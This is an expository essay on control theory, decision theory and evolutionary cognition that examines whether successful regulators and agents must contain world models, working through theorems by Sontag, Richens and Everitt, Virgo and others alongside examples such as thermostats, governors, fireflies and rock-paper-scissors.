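Perfect regulation alone does not imply that a system contains a model. Sontag, in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, points out that a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly without one. A sealed cellar, for example, stays dark all day without anything in it tracking the sun. Sontag therefore also requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the incoming signal.

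The model also doesn't have to be in the controller. *The Internal Model Principle* (Żak, 2018) shows that when a machine has to follow a given signal, it is enough for the controller and the machine together to contain the signal's dynamics. Even the right model doesn't guarantee that the machine will follow the signal. In one of Żak's examples, a controller with the right model for a steadily rising signal makes the system unstable, so the error grows.

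The most restrictive condition is that the error must be exactly zero. If the owner of the milling machine can tolerate a swing of 0.01, strong proportional feedback is enough, without a model. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) shows that for some problems with uncertain dynamics, no smooth controller with finitely many variables can robustly achieve exactly zero error.

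Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that if there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, the controller has to keep reacting even when it is on target. It then no longer runs by itself, so the proof doesn't apply. A model would still be useful for removing the regular part of the milling machine's ripple, but it wouldn't be strictly necessary.

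The model also has to be accurate. If the disturbance oscillates 10% faster than the controller's model of it, the speed still swings by about 0.23, compared with 0.67 without control. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) examines how far engineers can relax the requirement that the model match the disturbance exactly.

### Thermostats and governors

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. It does this without forecasts or any information about the weather, the insulation or open windows. A person who wanted the room to be cold could keep the heating off by holding a candle under the sensor, but the weather does not respond to the thermostat.

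James Watt's governor kept a steam engine's speed steady in a similar way. The engine turned a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, and when it slowed down, they dropped and reopened the valve. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition might work without internal representations. Critics replied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Even if they are right, the angle represents only the current speed and does not by itself predict anything.

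Neither device contradicts the theorems, because neither regulates perfectly. When the engine drives a heavier load, the valve has to stay wider open. It does so only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. So under a constant extra load, the engine settles slightly below its intended speed.

The internal model principle explains what is missing. A constant disturbance has the simplest possible dynamics, ẇ = 0, so the controller needs a part that can hold any constant value by itself. Engineers use an integrator, which adds up past errors:

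ṁ = x, with u = −m.

As long as the engine is too slow, the running total of the error keeps changing and opens the valve further. When the error reaches zero, the total and the valve stay where they are. The total then equals the disturbance and predicts it correctly for as long as the load stays the same. In this simplest case, the total therefore meets the literal definition of a world model, though it is only a running sum.

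Conant and Ashby considered devices that react to errors primitive. A cow that produces more heat when its blood temperature falls can respond only after its blood has cooled. If sensors in its skin detect cold air, it can respond before then. Conant and Ashby concluded that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never eliminate variation in the outcome. The milling machine's controller is a counterexample. It receives only the error, but it eventually eliminates that error because the disturbance is regular enough to predict.

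The thermostat is still good evidence for a modest version of the optionality thesis. It can do without predictions because its mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. If a room is a degree too cold for five minutes, for example, the heating can warm it again. A regulator whose first error is fatal can't rely on correcting errors after they happen.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model so that such devices fit the idea that every good regulator has one. In its theorem, a regulator has a model if the beliefs an outside observer ascribes to it change in a consistent way.

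Let x be the state of the agent and y the state of its environment. The observer first chooses which pairs (x, y) count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set C of good pairs has the property that, once the agent and its environment are in C, they stay there. The observer then interprets an agent in state x as believing that its environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in C}.

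Each of these beliefs is a list of possible states, without probabilities. After an action and a new observation, the agent must keep every state that is still possible, but it may forget information and so keep states it could have ruled out.

Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when a thermostat's heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees, switches it off at 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The temperature then cycles between 19 and 21. C contains four pairs: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

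These beliefs change as they should. If the thermostat is on and its belief is "19 or 20", the temperature after one step of heating must be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, only 21 remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief is "20 or 21", which is correct but less precise than the reading allows.

The general proof is short. If y is on the list for x, the pair (x, y) is in C. The next pair, (x′, y′), must then also be in C, so y′ is on the list for x′. The argument also works in reverse. Virgo and colleagues therefore show that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it as having consistent beliefs according to which it meets its goals. They prove this only for deterministic, discrete-time systems and say that extending it to systems that involve chance is not obvious.

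The theorem does not assume perfect regulation, but it covers some very simple objects. A doorstop has only one state, so its ascribed belief is always the whole of C. The observer can describe it as believing that the world is in one of the acceptable states and concluding at every step that this must still be true. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change as she uses evidence to eliminate suspects. Most regulators lie between the two.

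Much of the ascribed model is in the observer's description. The beliefs ascribed to the thermostat are about a room that warms and cools by one degree per step, but the thermostat contains only a switch and a sensor. An observer who chose a different goal or a different set C would ascribe different beliefs to the same device, though the device's real behaviour would still have to fit the interpretation. *The internal model principle* raises a related worry about Wonham's theorem, that any controller matches any environment if one describes both so coarsely that each has only one state.

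Conant and Ashby thought that designers should start by building a model because every good regulator must be one. Virgo and colleagues reject this inference. Someone who makes a doorstop doesn't have to represent doors inside it. The general claim that regulators must have models is therefore true in their sense of "model", but we can't infer from it what to build or what we will find inside a device. The claim doesn't refute the optionality thesis, whose defenders can accept that a doorstop has a model in this sense. It doesn't support the reactivity thesis either, because the proof is the same whether the environment is unaffected by the agent, responds mechanically or contains other actors.

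Anyone using the theorem against the optionality thesis would have to show that a particular regulator's model is not trivial. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of triviality, but a natural candidate is R, which Marstaller and colleagues used to measure what the internal states of block-catching creatures added to current sensor readings. The doorstop scores zero because it has only one state. The thermostat also scores zero, even though its ascribed beliefs change, because its sensor already gives the exact temperature.

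## Why a wide range of tasks calls for a model

A doorstop and a thermostat can work without predictions in large part because each has only one job. An agent that faces many tasks, or one task under many conditions, may need a model even if nothing around it reacts. The view that variety creates the need for models is the main rival to the reactivity thesis, which attributes that need to other actors.

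Thane Ruthenis gives an informal version of this explanation, arguing that stored responses fail once new situations are too unlike the stored ones. Suppose situations differ in a single feature, measured from 0 to 1, and an action stored for one situation works in any other within 0.05 of it. Ten evenly spaced cases then cover the whole range. If situations differ in six such features and must match that closely on each, the agent needs a million (10^6) cases.

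The agent can postpone the problem by adding its own successes to its stock of cases, but it then needs a way to judge how well it has done. Ruthenis argues that the model the agent eventually needs is a probability distribution over present situations. It is less clear whether the agent must also predict the results of its actions.

Ruthenis assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, and also that similar observations come from similar situations. The second assumption requires a careful definition of "observation", because closing one's eyes changes nearly everything one observes but hardly changes the situation in any way that matters. The theorems below don't rely on any measure of similarity and start instead from how well the agent performs.

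### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well under a large enough range of changes to that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it predicts what will happen if someone changes one of them.

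Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's payoff depends only on its decision and on variables that the decision doesn't affect. The commuter's choice about his umbrella meets this condition, because carrying it changes how wet he gets but not whether it rains. The theorem therefore covers environments that are passive in the strict sense, which stand still or change by themselves. They also assume that the best policy depends on how likely different conditions are. This excludes a commuter who doesn't mind getting wet, since he would never carry an umbrella and could ignore the weather.

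The agent has to choose well after any "local intervention", a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a constant amount. It also has to choose well under random mixtures of such changes. The agent can't practise under the new conditions, but it is told what has changed. This information makes the task easier, so an agent without it would need at least the same knowledge.

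The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. For example, suppose it rains on 30% of all days and on 80% of cloudy days. The commuter must decide before looking outside, and he carries the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. An experimenter who controls the weather announces that she will make the sky cloudy with probability m and otherwise keep the day dry. If clouds bring rain, the chance of rain is 0.8m, so he should start carrying the umbrella once m exceeds 1/4. If clouds and rain only share a cause, such as low pressure, it rains on 30% of the days with artificial clouds. The overall chance of rain is then 0.3m, so he should start only once m exceeds 2/3.

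An observer who sees where the commuter switches can therefore tell whether clouds cause rain. The observer couldn't learn this from past weather records, because they show the same 30% and 80% either way. A commuter who knows only the correlation does perfectly well until someone changes the cloud cover.

Repeating this for other variables recovers the whole causal network behind the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average, require very finely tuned environments. If the agent falls short of the best payoff by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be lost. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, to measure how quickly the recovered model deteriorates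 as the agent's decisions get worse.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She can't try out random decisions to see what happens. To assess the patients' risks well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem challenges the optionality thesis because it applies to passive environments, where the case for doing without a model looked strongest. However, it assumes the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and few agents face such a wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes need only part of the causal model. They also expect the result to extend to tasks where decisions affect the environment, but they haven't proved this.

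### Pursuing many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other state. This rules out the lock that seals itself, Hutter's heaven and hell, and Sokoban, where a box in a corner is stuck for good.

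The theorem covers environments that respond mechanically to the agent's actions. It also covers environments that change by themselves, as long as their conditions keep recurring, as weather conditions do. If the environment includes an actor that adapts to the agent's past actions, the theorem applies only if that actor follows a fixed rule and the agent can see everything the actor remembers. The theorem doesn't apply if the actor predicts the agent, because the transition probabilities would then depend on the agent's policy.

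A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert her. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds).

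With δ = 0.5, it needs only half the best achievable chance of success.

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities, as the example of a robot pushing a door shows. Each push opens the door with probability p = 0.3, and the door then closes again. An interrogator asks the robot to press a blue or red button and then push the door ten times. If the robot pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the button for the likelier outcome.

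When k is 2, "at most k" has a probability of 38%, so the robot should press red. When k is 3, the probability rises to 65%, so it should press blue. The interrogator sees the robot switch to blue at k = 3 and estimates p as (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the robot switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, but not by much. If its failure rate is 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4 with ten pushes, for estimates between 0.15 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, it has to switch between 28 and 32, so the estimate lies between 0.275 and 0.315. Longer goals therefore force even a mediocre agent to reflect the true probability quite closely. The general bound on the error in the estimate p̂ is

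|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push counts as two sub-goals and the button as one, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201, for which the bound is about 0.065. The interrogator can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome to get a full set of transition probabilities, which is enough to predict the results of any plan.

The researchers tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error.

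| Greatest depth of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly improved the estimates, presumably because the remaining error came mostly from what the agents hadn't learned. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The estimates were still fairly accurate, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

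The experiment is less informative about whether agents need models, because each agent had estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with those estimates. The results show that the procedure can recover a model built into an agent, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The same paper proves that some agents don't need such a model. Suppose that every goal is to be in one of a certain set of states immediately after the first action. A perfect agent then has to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that is. Its choices are always compatible with an environment in which all actions have the same effects, since every choice is equally good there. Such an environment, which meets the passive condition, could have any transition probabilities, so the agent's choices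 put no limits on them.

Agents without long-term goals can also need models. The commuter decides one day at a time, yet the point at which he switches reveals a probability, as do the purchases of a woman who bets on the weather at prices that vary at random. The next-step goals in the theorem are all-or-nothing, so only the ranking of the actions matters for them. When the stakes or the conditions vary, the sizes of the probabilities matter too, even for a single decision. Long goals have a similar effect because they let the interrogator ask how often something will happen, and not only whether it is more likely after one action than after another.

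### Weaker premises and weaker conclusions

According to the 2025 theorem, an agent that keeps to any fixed failure rate below 1 on long enough goals must have a nearly perfect model. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, cast doubt on whether such agents exist. They prove that an imperfect, deterministic agent that responds only to the goal and the present state can't keep to a single failure rate at every depth. Errors compound, so an agent that manages one step 99% as often as the best policy will manage 100 such steps in a row only 37% as often.

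Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition's probability p. If the agent passes, the error in the estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this bound is 0.032, compared with 0.069 for the 2025 bound. At n = 1,000 the older bound is slightly better, at 0.022 against 0.027, because the second term of the newer bound doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. The tester also has to know p already to certify that the agent has it right.

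On this view, an agent can model the steps that its tasks depend on, such as logging in to a website, and be completely wrong about the rest of its environment. So a varied set of tasks requires the agent to model only what those tasks test.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

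Cifuentes also makes the goals much simpler. The interrogator's offer about ten pushes covers 1,024 possible sequences of results, but a choice between just two sequences can be very informative. Suppose the robot would rather bet on the door staying shut three times in a row than on its opening at the first push, but would rather bet on its opening than on its staying shut four times in a row. If the robot always chooses the likelier outcome, then

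(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³,

so p must be between 0.276 and 0.318.

Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. The agent sees only observations, but its goals concern the underlying states. It can satisfy them by acting at random until it has tried the right action in the right state often enough, so it may achieve a goal without finding out that it has. It needs to know the probability only for its first choice. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that it fails if the goals concern observations instead. For example, if all states look the same, an agent can do as well as possible without knowing how they change. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

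Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains why hidden states cause trouble. The agent's choices then depend on averages over all the states that fit its observations, and different hidden worlds can produce the same averages. Nayebi therefore asks which distinctions the agent's memory has to preserve. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions, and the bet itself doesn't affect the environment. If the event's probability differs from one half by m, and the agent bets on the wrong side with probability w, it loses a fraction

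w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the best achievable chance of winning.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 after one history of observations and 0.2 after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way in both cases. If the histories are equally common, it bets on the less likely outcome half the time, and its average loss is 0.5 × 1.2/1.6, or 37.5%. An agent that does better than this must store something that distinguishes the two histories, even if its environment is passive and contains no other actors.

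This generalizes what the weather example showed about internal state. Nayebi assumes only good average performance and allows the agent to choose at random. But an agent can preserve a distinction without having a model. The scorekeeper who keeps a fading tally of weather reports would meet the requirement if his tally distinguished the histories that the bets test.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, do without a variety of goals. Their agent has one reward function, which differs between at least two states, and a policy that assigns one action to each state. In a world with n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. Suppose someone knows nothing about the world and considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Swapping the labels on the actions can turn any policy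 into any other, so each policy is the best one in an equal share of possible worlds. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of what they were, which provides

log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

With two states and two actions, this comes to two bits. If only one state gives a reward, the policy shows which action in each state is more likely to lead to it. Learning this raises that action's expected probability of reaching the rewarded state from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the other action's to 1/3.

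The result holds even if the agent cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about next-step agents, because the agent's choices make some transition probabilities more plausible than others without ruling any out.

The amount of information is also very small. For 20 states and five actions it is about 46 bits, whereas describing that world takes 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Writing the policy out as a table takes the same 46 bits, so an agent that consists only of the table contains them too. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take. Their result also does not cover passive environments, where actions don't affect the states. Every policy earns the same reward in such environments, which are among the rare exceptions that the proof excludes.

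The table lists the kinds of environment each result covers. None of the results requires a reactive actor, although some could include one if its whole memory is part of the environment's state.

| Result | What the agent has to do well | Environments covered | What its behaviour must reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | One decision under many changed conditions | Standing still; changing by itself | The causes of its payoff |
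| *General agents contain world models* | Many goals with many steps | Changing by itself, if conditions recur; mechanical response | All transition probabilities |
| Lu and colleagues | Goals that test one transition | Changing by itself, if conditions recur; mechanical response | The probability of that transition |
| Cifuentes | Many goals about states that may be hidden | Changing by itself, if conditions recur; mechanical response | All transition probabilities |
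| Nayebi | Bets on future observations | Standing still; changing by itself; mechanical response | Differences between histories |
| Harwood and colleagues | One reward function | Mechanical response | n log₂ m bits about the world |

### Containing a model and using one

Someone could accept all these theorems and still doubt that the agents have models in any interesting sense. After thousands of questions, the interrogator can calculate how often the door opens, but the robot may never have calculated it. Similarly, if a clerk accepts or refuses bets according to a printed list, his decisions reveal the probabilities behind the list, though he may not know what the bets are about.

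*General agents contain world models* claims that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model for planning or anything else.

The robot still differs importantly from the lock machine, whose counter is informative only to someone who already knows how locks work. The robot's interrogator needs no knowledge of doors. The same questions and arithmetic work for every competent agent in every environment the theorem covers, so the information about the door must come from the robot. Not every successful policy counts as a model under the theorem, since next-step agents can be perfect without one. But if a world model is any internal structure from which one can predict the results of actions, the robot has one, even if it is scattered over thousands of separate responses.

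How likely the robot is to store its knowledge in such a scattered form depends on its memory. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. If the interrogator asks 100 questions about each, a look-up table with 200,000 rows can supply all the first moves. A list of 2,000 probabilities and a rule for comparing them can do the same. The list is also useful for goals the interrogator never mentioned, and Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent with limited memory and wide competence therefore has a strong reason to store something like the list. This is Ruthenis's point about the limited stock again, and it is still only an argument about economy, because the theorems put no limit on the agent's memory.

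Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by altering the supposed model and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, as Bush and colleagues did with the plans inside a Sokoban network. *General agents contain world models* warns that this can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. That is a fair objection to making the expectation part of the definition of a model, but it seems weaker against the Sokoban experiments, because the network could easily have ignored the altered plan.

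An agent can also use a model that its choices don't reveal. If it predicts well but plans badly, it may fail so many goals that the interrogator learns little from its choices, even though examining its internals might show an intact model. So whether a model can be recovered from an agent's choices is a separate question from whether the agent uses one.

The theorems count against the optionality thesis if it means that an agent could be good at a wide range of long tasks without having learned how its environment works, but they leave open whether a capable agent must consult a separate internal model. They also assume that the agent must do well at each task without practising it first. The robot has to meet this standard because pressing a button commits it, just as dialling a code on a self-sealing lock uses up a try. The standard doesn't apply to an agent that can fail and start again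 as often as it likes.

The 2025 paper also suggests that its theorem could replace some well-known explanations of how advanced cognitive abilities evolved, including the theory that social complexity drove their evolution. The tasks in the proof are simple either-or choices in a world with a single agent. If animals had to get such choices right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill them, they would need a world model whether or not they lived in groups.

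This is a good reason to reject the claim that only reactive actors create a need for models, but it is much weaker evidence about what happened in evolution. Animals rarely face goals like making a door open at most three times in ten, and Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural. Other animals may also have been a major source of the variety that made models worth having.

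## When other actors react to the agent

People who study how minds evolved have come closest to arguing for the reactivity thesis. In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) began by asking why apes reason so well in the laboratory when he knew of no wild chimpanzee that had used its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he had watched for two months seemed to lead the simplest lives in the forest. Even fishing for termites, one of the chimpanzees' cleverest techniques, didn't seem to require much reasoning. A researcher who tried it could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it in, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee.

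This is very close to the search thesis. The mound will still be there tomorrow, so an ape can keep poking it until something works. Humphrey distinguished creative intelligence from learning what usually follows what, and concluded that creative intelligence evolved mainly for dealing with other members of the group. In his reading of *Robinson Crusoe*, life on the island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived.

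Nicholas Humphrey wrote that the evidence a social animal relies on is "ephemeral, ambiguous and liable to change", partly because of what the animal itself does. He compared social life to chess, in which each move can draw several replies and a player has to plan for a branching tree of possibilities. Suppose a player has three options per turn. Someone planning four moves in a puzzle chooses among 3^4, or 81, sequences. If a rival also has three options and replies after each move, a complete plan needs a choice for every series of replies so far. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 choices, and 3^40, or about 12 billion billion, possible plans. The player can avoid most of this work by predicting which replies are likely.

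Humphrey also described a ratchet that applies to social problems but not to physical ones such as climbing a mountain. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if cleverness brings social success, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last.

The branching doesn't require a rival, because someone planning around four days of unpredictable weather faces the same 40 choices if there are three kinds of weather. Humphrey's own examples also blur the line between actors and things. He wrote that nature "will not transact with men", but qualified this with the example of a gardener, whose care changes how the roses grow, which in turn changes the care they need. To test his theory, he proposed a task in which conditions keep changing, partly because of what the subject does, and he was happy for the "social partner" to be a computer-controlled device. If a machine can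 create the problem, the problem depends on how the surroundings respond, whether or not anything in them has aims.

His theory predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. He admitted that wolves and orang-utans look like exceptions, and that there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

### Signals that rivals corrupt

Rivals can also mislead an agent. The central idea of Sterelny's *Thought in a hostile world* (2003) is that thought is a response to threat, since enemies lie, hide and pretend to be something else. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) explains the theory, starting with a "detection system", which links a single cue to a single response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. Such a system needs few resources and works well in a transparent environment, where simple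 cues reliably indicate what matters. In a translucent environment, the same cue can have several causes. An environment is hostile when other living things have made it translucent because they gain from misleading the animal.

Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates. Suppose a firefly gains 1 unit by approaching a mate and loses 20 by approaching a predator. If a fraction q of the flashes are fake, approaching pays on average when

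1 − q > 20q,

which means that q must be below 1/21, or about 5%. Now suppose he can check a second cue, which every real mate gives but predators can imitate only one time in ten. If he approaches only when both cues are present, the condition becomes 1 − q > 2q, so he can tolerate fakes up to a third of the time. A glowing fungus that happened to look like a mate would pose the same problem, but it wouldn't evolve a copy of the second cue because fireflies had started checking for it.

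Sterelny calls the use of several cues robust tracking. Reed warblers, whose nests cuckoos exploit, judge an egg by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. That last cue requires internal state. An animal that tracks something robustly and can also respond to it in several ways has what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks something in the world but isn't dedicated to controlling one particular behaviour. A predictive model could use this kind of information, although the representation isn't itself a prediction.

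Spurrett stresses that hostility alone doesn't mean an animal will evolve any of this, because natural selection favours better tracking only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The theory also allows an environment to be translucent simply because it is varied, even without rivals.

Sterelny went further, suggesting that true decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to track one another's minds. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts this. If an animal recognises a fruit tree and uses this to find shade when hot and food when hungry, the representation already serves more than one purpose. The same is true of a rat that, on hearing a bell, presses a lever when hungry but pulls a chain when thirsty. Neither animal has to deal with a rival. Papineau adds that such flexibility may still be uncommon, since frogs seem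 to use separate visual information for catching prey and avoiding obstacles. Christensen, another critic, traces Sterelny's most complex control system back to the origin of the nervous system, a claim that Walmsley (2022) disputes.

Other actors can also make the world easier to understand. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, points out that Sterelny gives cooperation an especially important role in human evolution, and that people improve their surroundings for one another with signs, symbols and language. Speakers usually want listeners to understand their words, even when they are lying. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, reports Sterelny's view that where nobody is tempted to deceive, signals become clearer and easier to decode. On this view, reactive actors are demanding largely because their interests conflict with the agent's.

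In a comment on John Wentworth's post about the agent structure problem, Thane Ruthenis imagines a thermostat that has to keep a room warm while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool it. The civilisation could cut the power, remove a wall or heat the sensor, and if one method failed it could invent another. Ruthenis suggests that simple rules are enough for a system that faces limited outside influences, but that a system needs much more if it must find ways to counter arbitrarily complex ones.

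Reactive actors can look for an agent's weak point, which is probably the best argument for treating them as special. Passive surroundings can be just as varied, but they don't search for conditions that make the agent fail. Suppose a device fails under one condition in a million. If one condition is drawn at random each day, the device will last about 2,700 years on average, but an enemy who has studied it can produce the failure condition tomorrow.

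### Rock-paper-scissors

Whether an agent facing an opponent needs a model still depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose a player earns 1 for winning a round of rock-paper-scissors, 0 for a draw and −1 for losing. If the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. If the opponent instead repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors, the player can win every round by counting to three and playing paper, scissors, rock.

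A third opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the player's last move. This opponent is reactive, and a player who sticks to one move loses every round after the first, while one who blindly repeats rock, scissors, paper wins all of those rounds. When she plays rock, the opponent answers with paper in the next round, just as she moves on to scissors. The table gives the average earnings per round in a long match.

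| Player's rule | Opponent who favours rock | Opponent who repeats a cycle | Opponent who beats the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Repeat paper, scissors, rock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat rock, scissors, paper | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose each move at random with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a fixed sequence can beat an opponent who reacts predictably. Once the player has won a round, she doesn't need to remember her place in the sequence if she can still see last round's hands. She can keep winning by copying the opponent's previous move.

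The random player needs no memory or model, and on average she breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who knows her strategy, as long as he can't predict her individual choices. A player who only wants to break even can therefore ignore what her opponent is thinking, even though he is the kind of actor the reactivity thesis is about.

She needs more to beat someone she doesn't know. Suppose her opponent either beats her last move or copies it, and she has just won with paper against rock. The first kind of opponent will now play scissors, so she should play rock. The second will play paper, so she should play scissors. The last round looks the same in both cases, so she has to remember something from earlier rounds.

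With two possible opponents, remembering one fact is enough. But there are nine combinations of moves in a round and three possible responses to each, so an opponent who reacts only to the last round could be following any of 3^9, or 19,683, fixed rules. She can keep a list of what this opponent does after each of the nine combinations, instead of storing a winning sequence for every rule. This list is a small world model, since it predicts how he will respond to her possible moves. She would need the same kind of list for a vending machine with an unknown rule of the same form.

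A learning opponent makes stored sequences of moves less useful. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that the agent always plays paper after scissors can start playing scissors at that point and win. To keep winning, the agent has to anticipate when the opponent will notice and what he will do next. If it can't, it can return to random play and earn 0 on average.

### Measuring performance when the opponent adapts

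An agent can try to learn good behaviour without predicting its opponent, simply by repeating what has worked. Arora and colleagues examine how far this can succeed, but they first had to change the usual way of measuring success. The standard measure, regret, compares the player's losses with those of the best single action:

regret = max over y of E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ].

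Here Xₜ is the player's action in round t, fₜ gives the loss (between 0 and 1), and y is the alternative action. The formula substitutes y but leaves the player's past actions in place, so it describes a case where she secretly plays y while the adversary reacts to what she really did.

This can reward bad behaviour. Suppose a man insults his manager every morning and then gets a miserable day whichever task he picks. Given the insult, no other task would have gone better, so his regret is low. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that does the same thing by provoking the adversary into making every option equally bad. Their alternative, policy regret, asks what would have happened if the player had chosen y all along:

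policy regret = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

No player can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the player has probability p of choosing a particular action first. The adversary causes no loss in the first round. If the player opened with that action, the adversary causes a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it never causes any loss. Over T rounds, the player loses p(T − 1) on average. Always playing a different action would have led to no loss, so the player's average policy regret is also p(T − 1). With three actions, at least one has a probability of 1/3 or more of being chosen first, so some adversary of this kind causes an average policy regret of at least 333 over 1,000 rounds.

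The proof covers players with or without models. As in Hutter's heaven and hell example, a model can't help a player who has no evidence about which first action to avoid, and the adversary doesn't need to be intelligent.

The result is more encouraging if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary behaves exactly as if the player had always chosen that action. The average loss over the batch is therefore a nearly fair test of it. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new policy regret is at most

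τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term allows for the m unrepresentative rounds in each batch, and the last term allows for any rounds left over at the end. Arora and colleagues give a formula for the batch length, which comes to about 35 for one standard algorithm with three actions and a million rounds. With batches of that length and an adversary who remembers only one round, the player loses at most about 0.057 more per round than if she had always played the best single action. She needs internal state to record how well each action has done, but she doesn't need to predict the adversary or even know how much he remembers.

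This guarantee is weak because it compares the player only with constant actions. Against the opponent who always beats the last move, every constant action loses nearly every round, so a player who uses batches meets the guarantee even though she loses at least 34 of every 35 rounds. She could do better by treating each repeating three-move sequence as a single option and trying all 27. She would still be searching in the world, but each extra move triples the number of sequences, and the method requires that the opponent not learn anything while she experiments.

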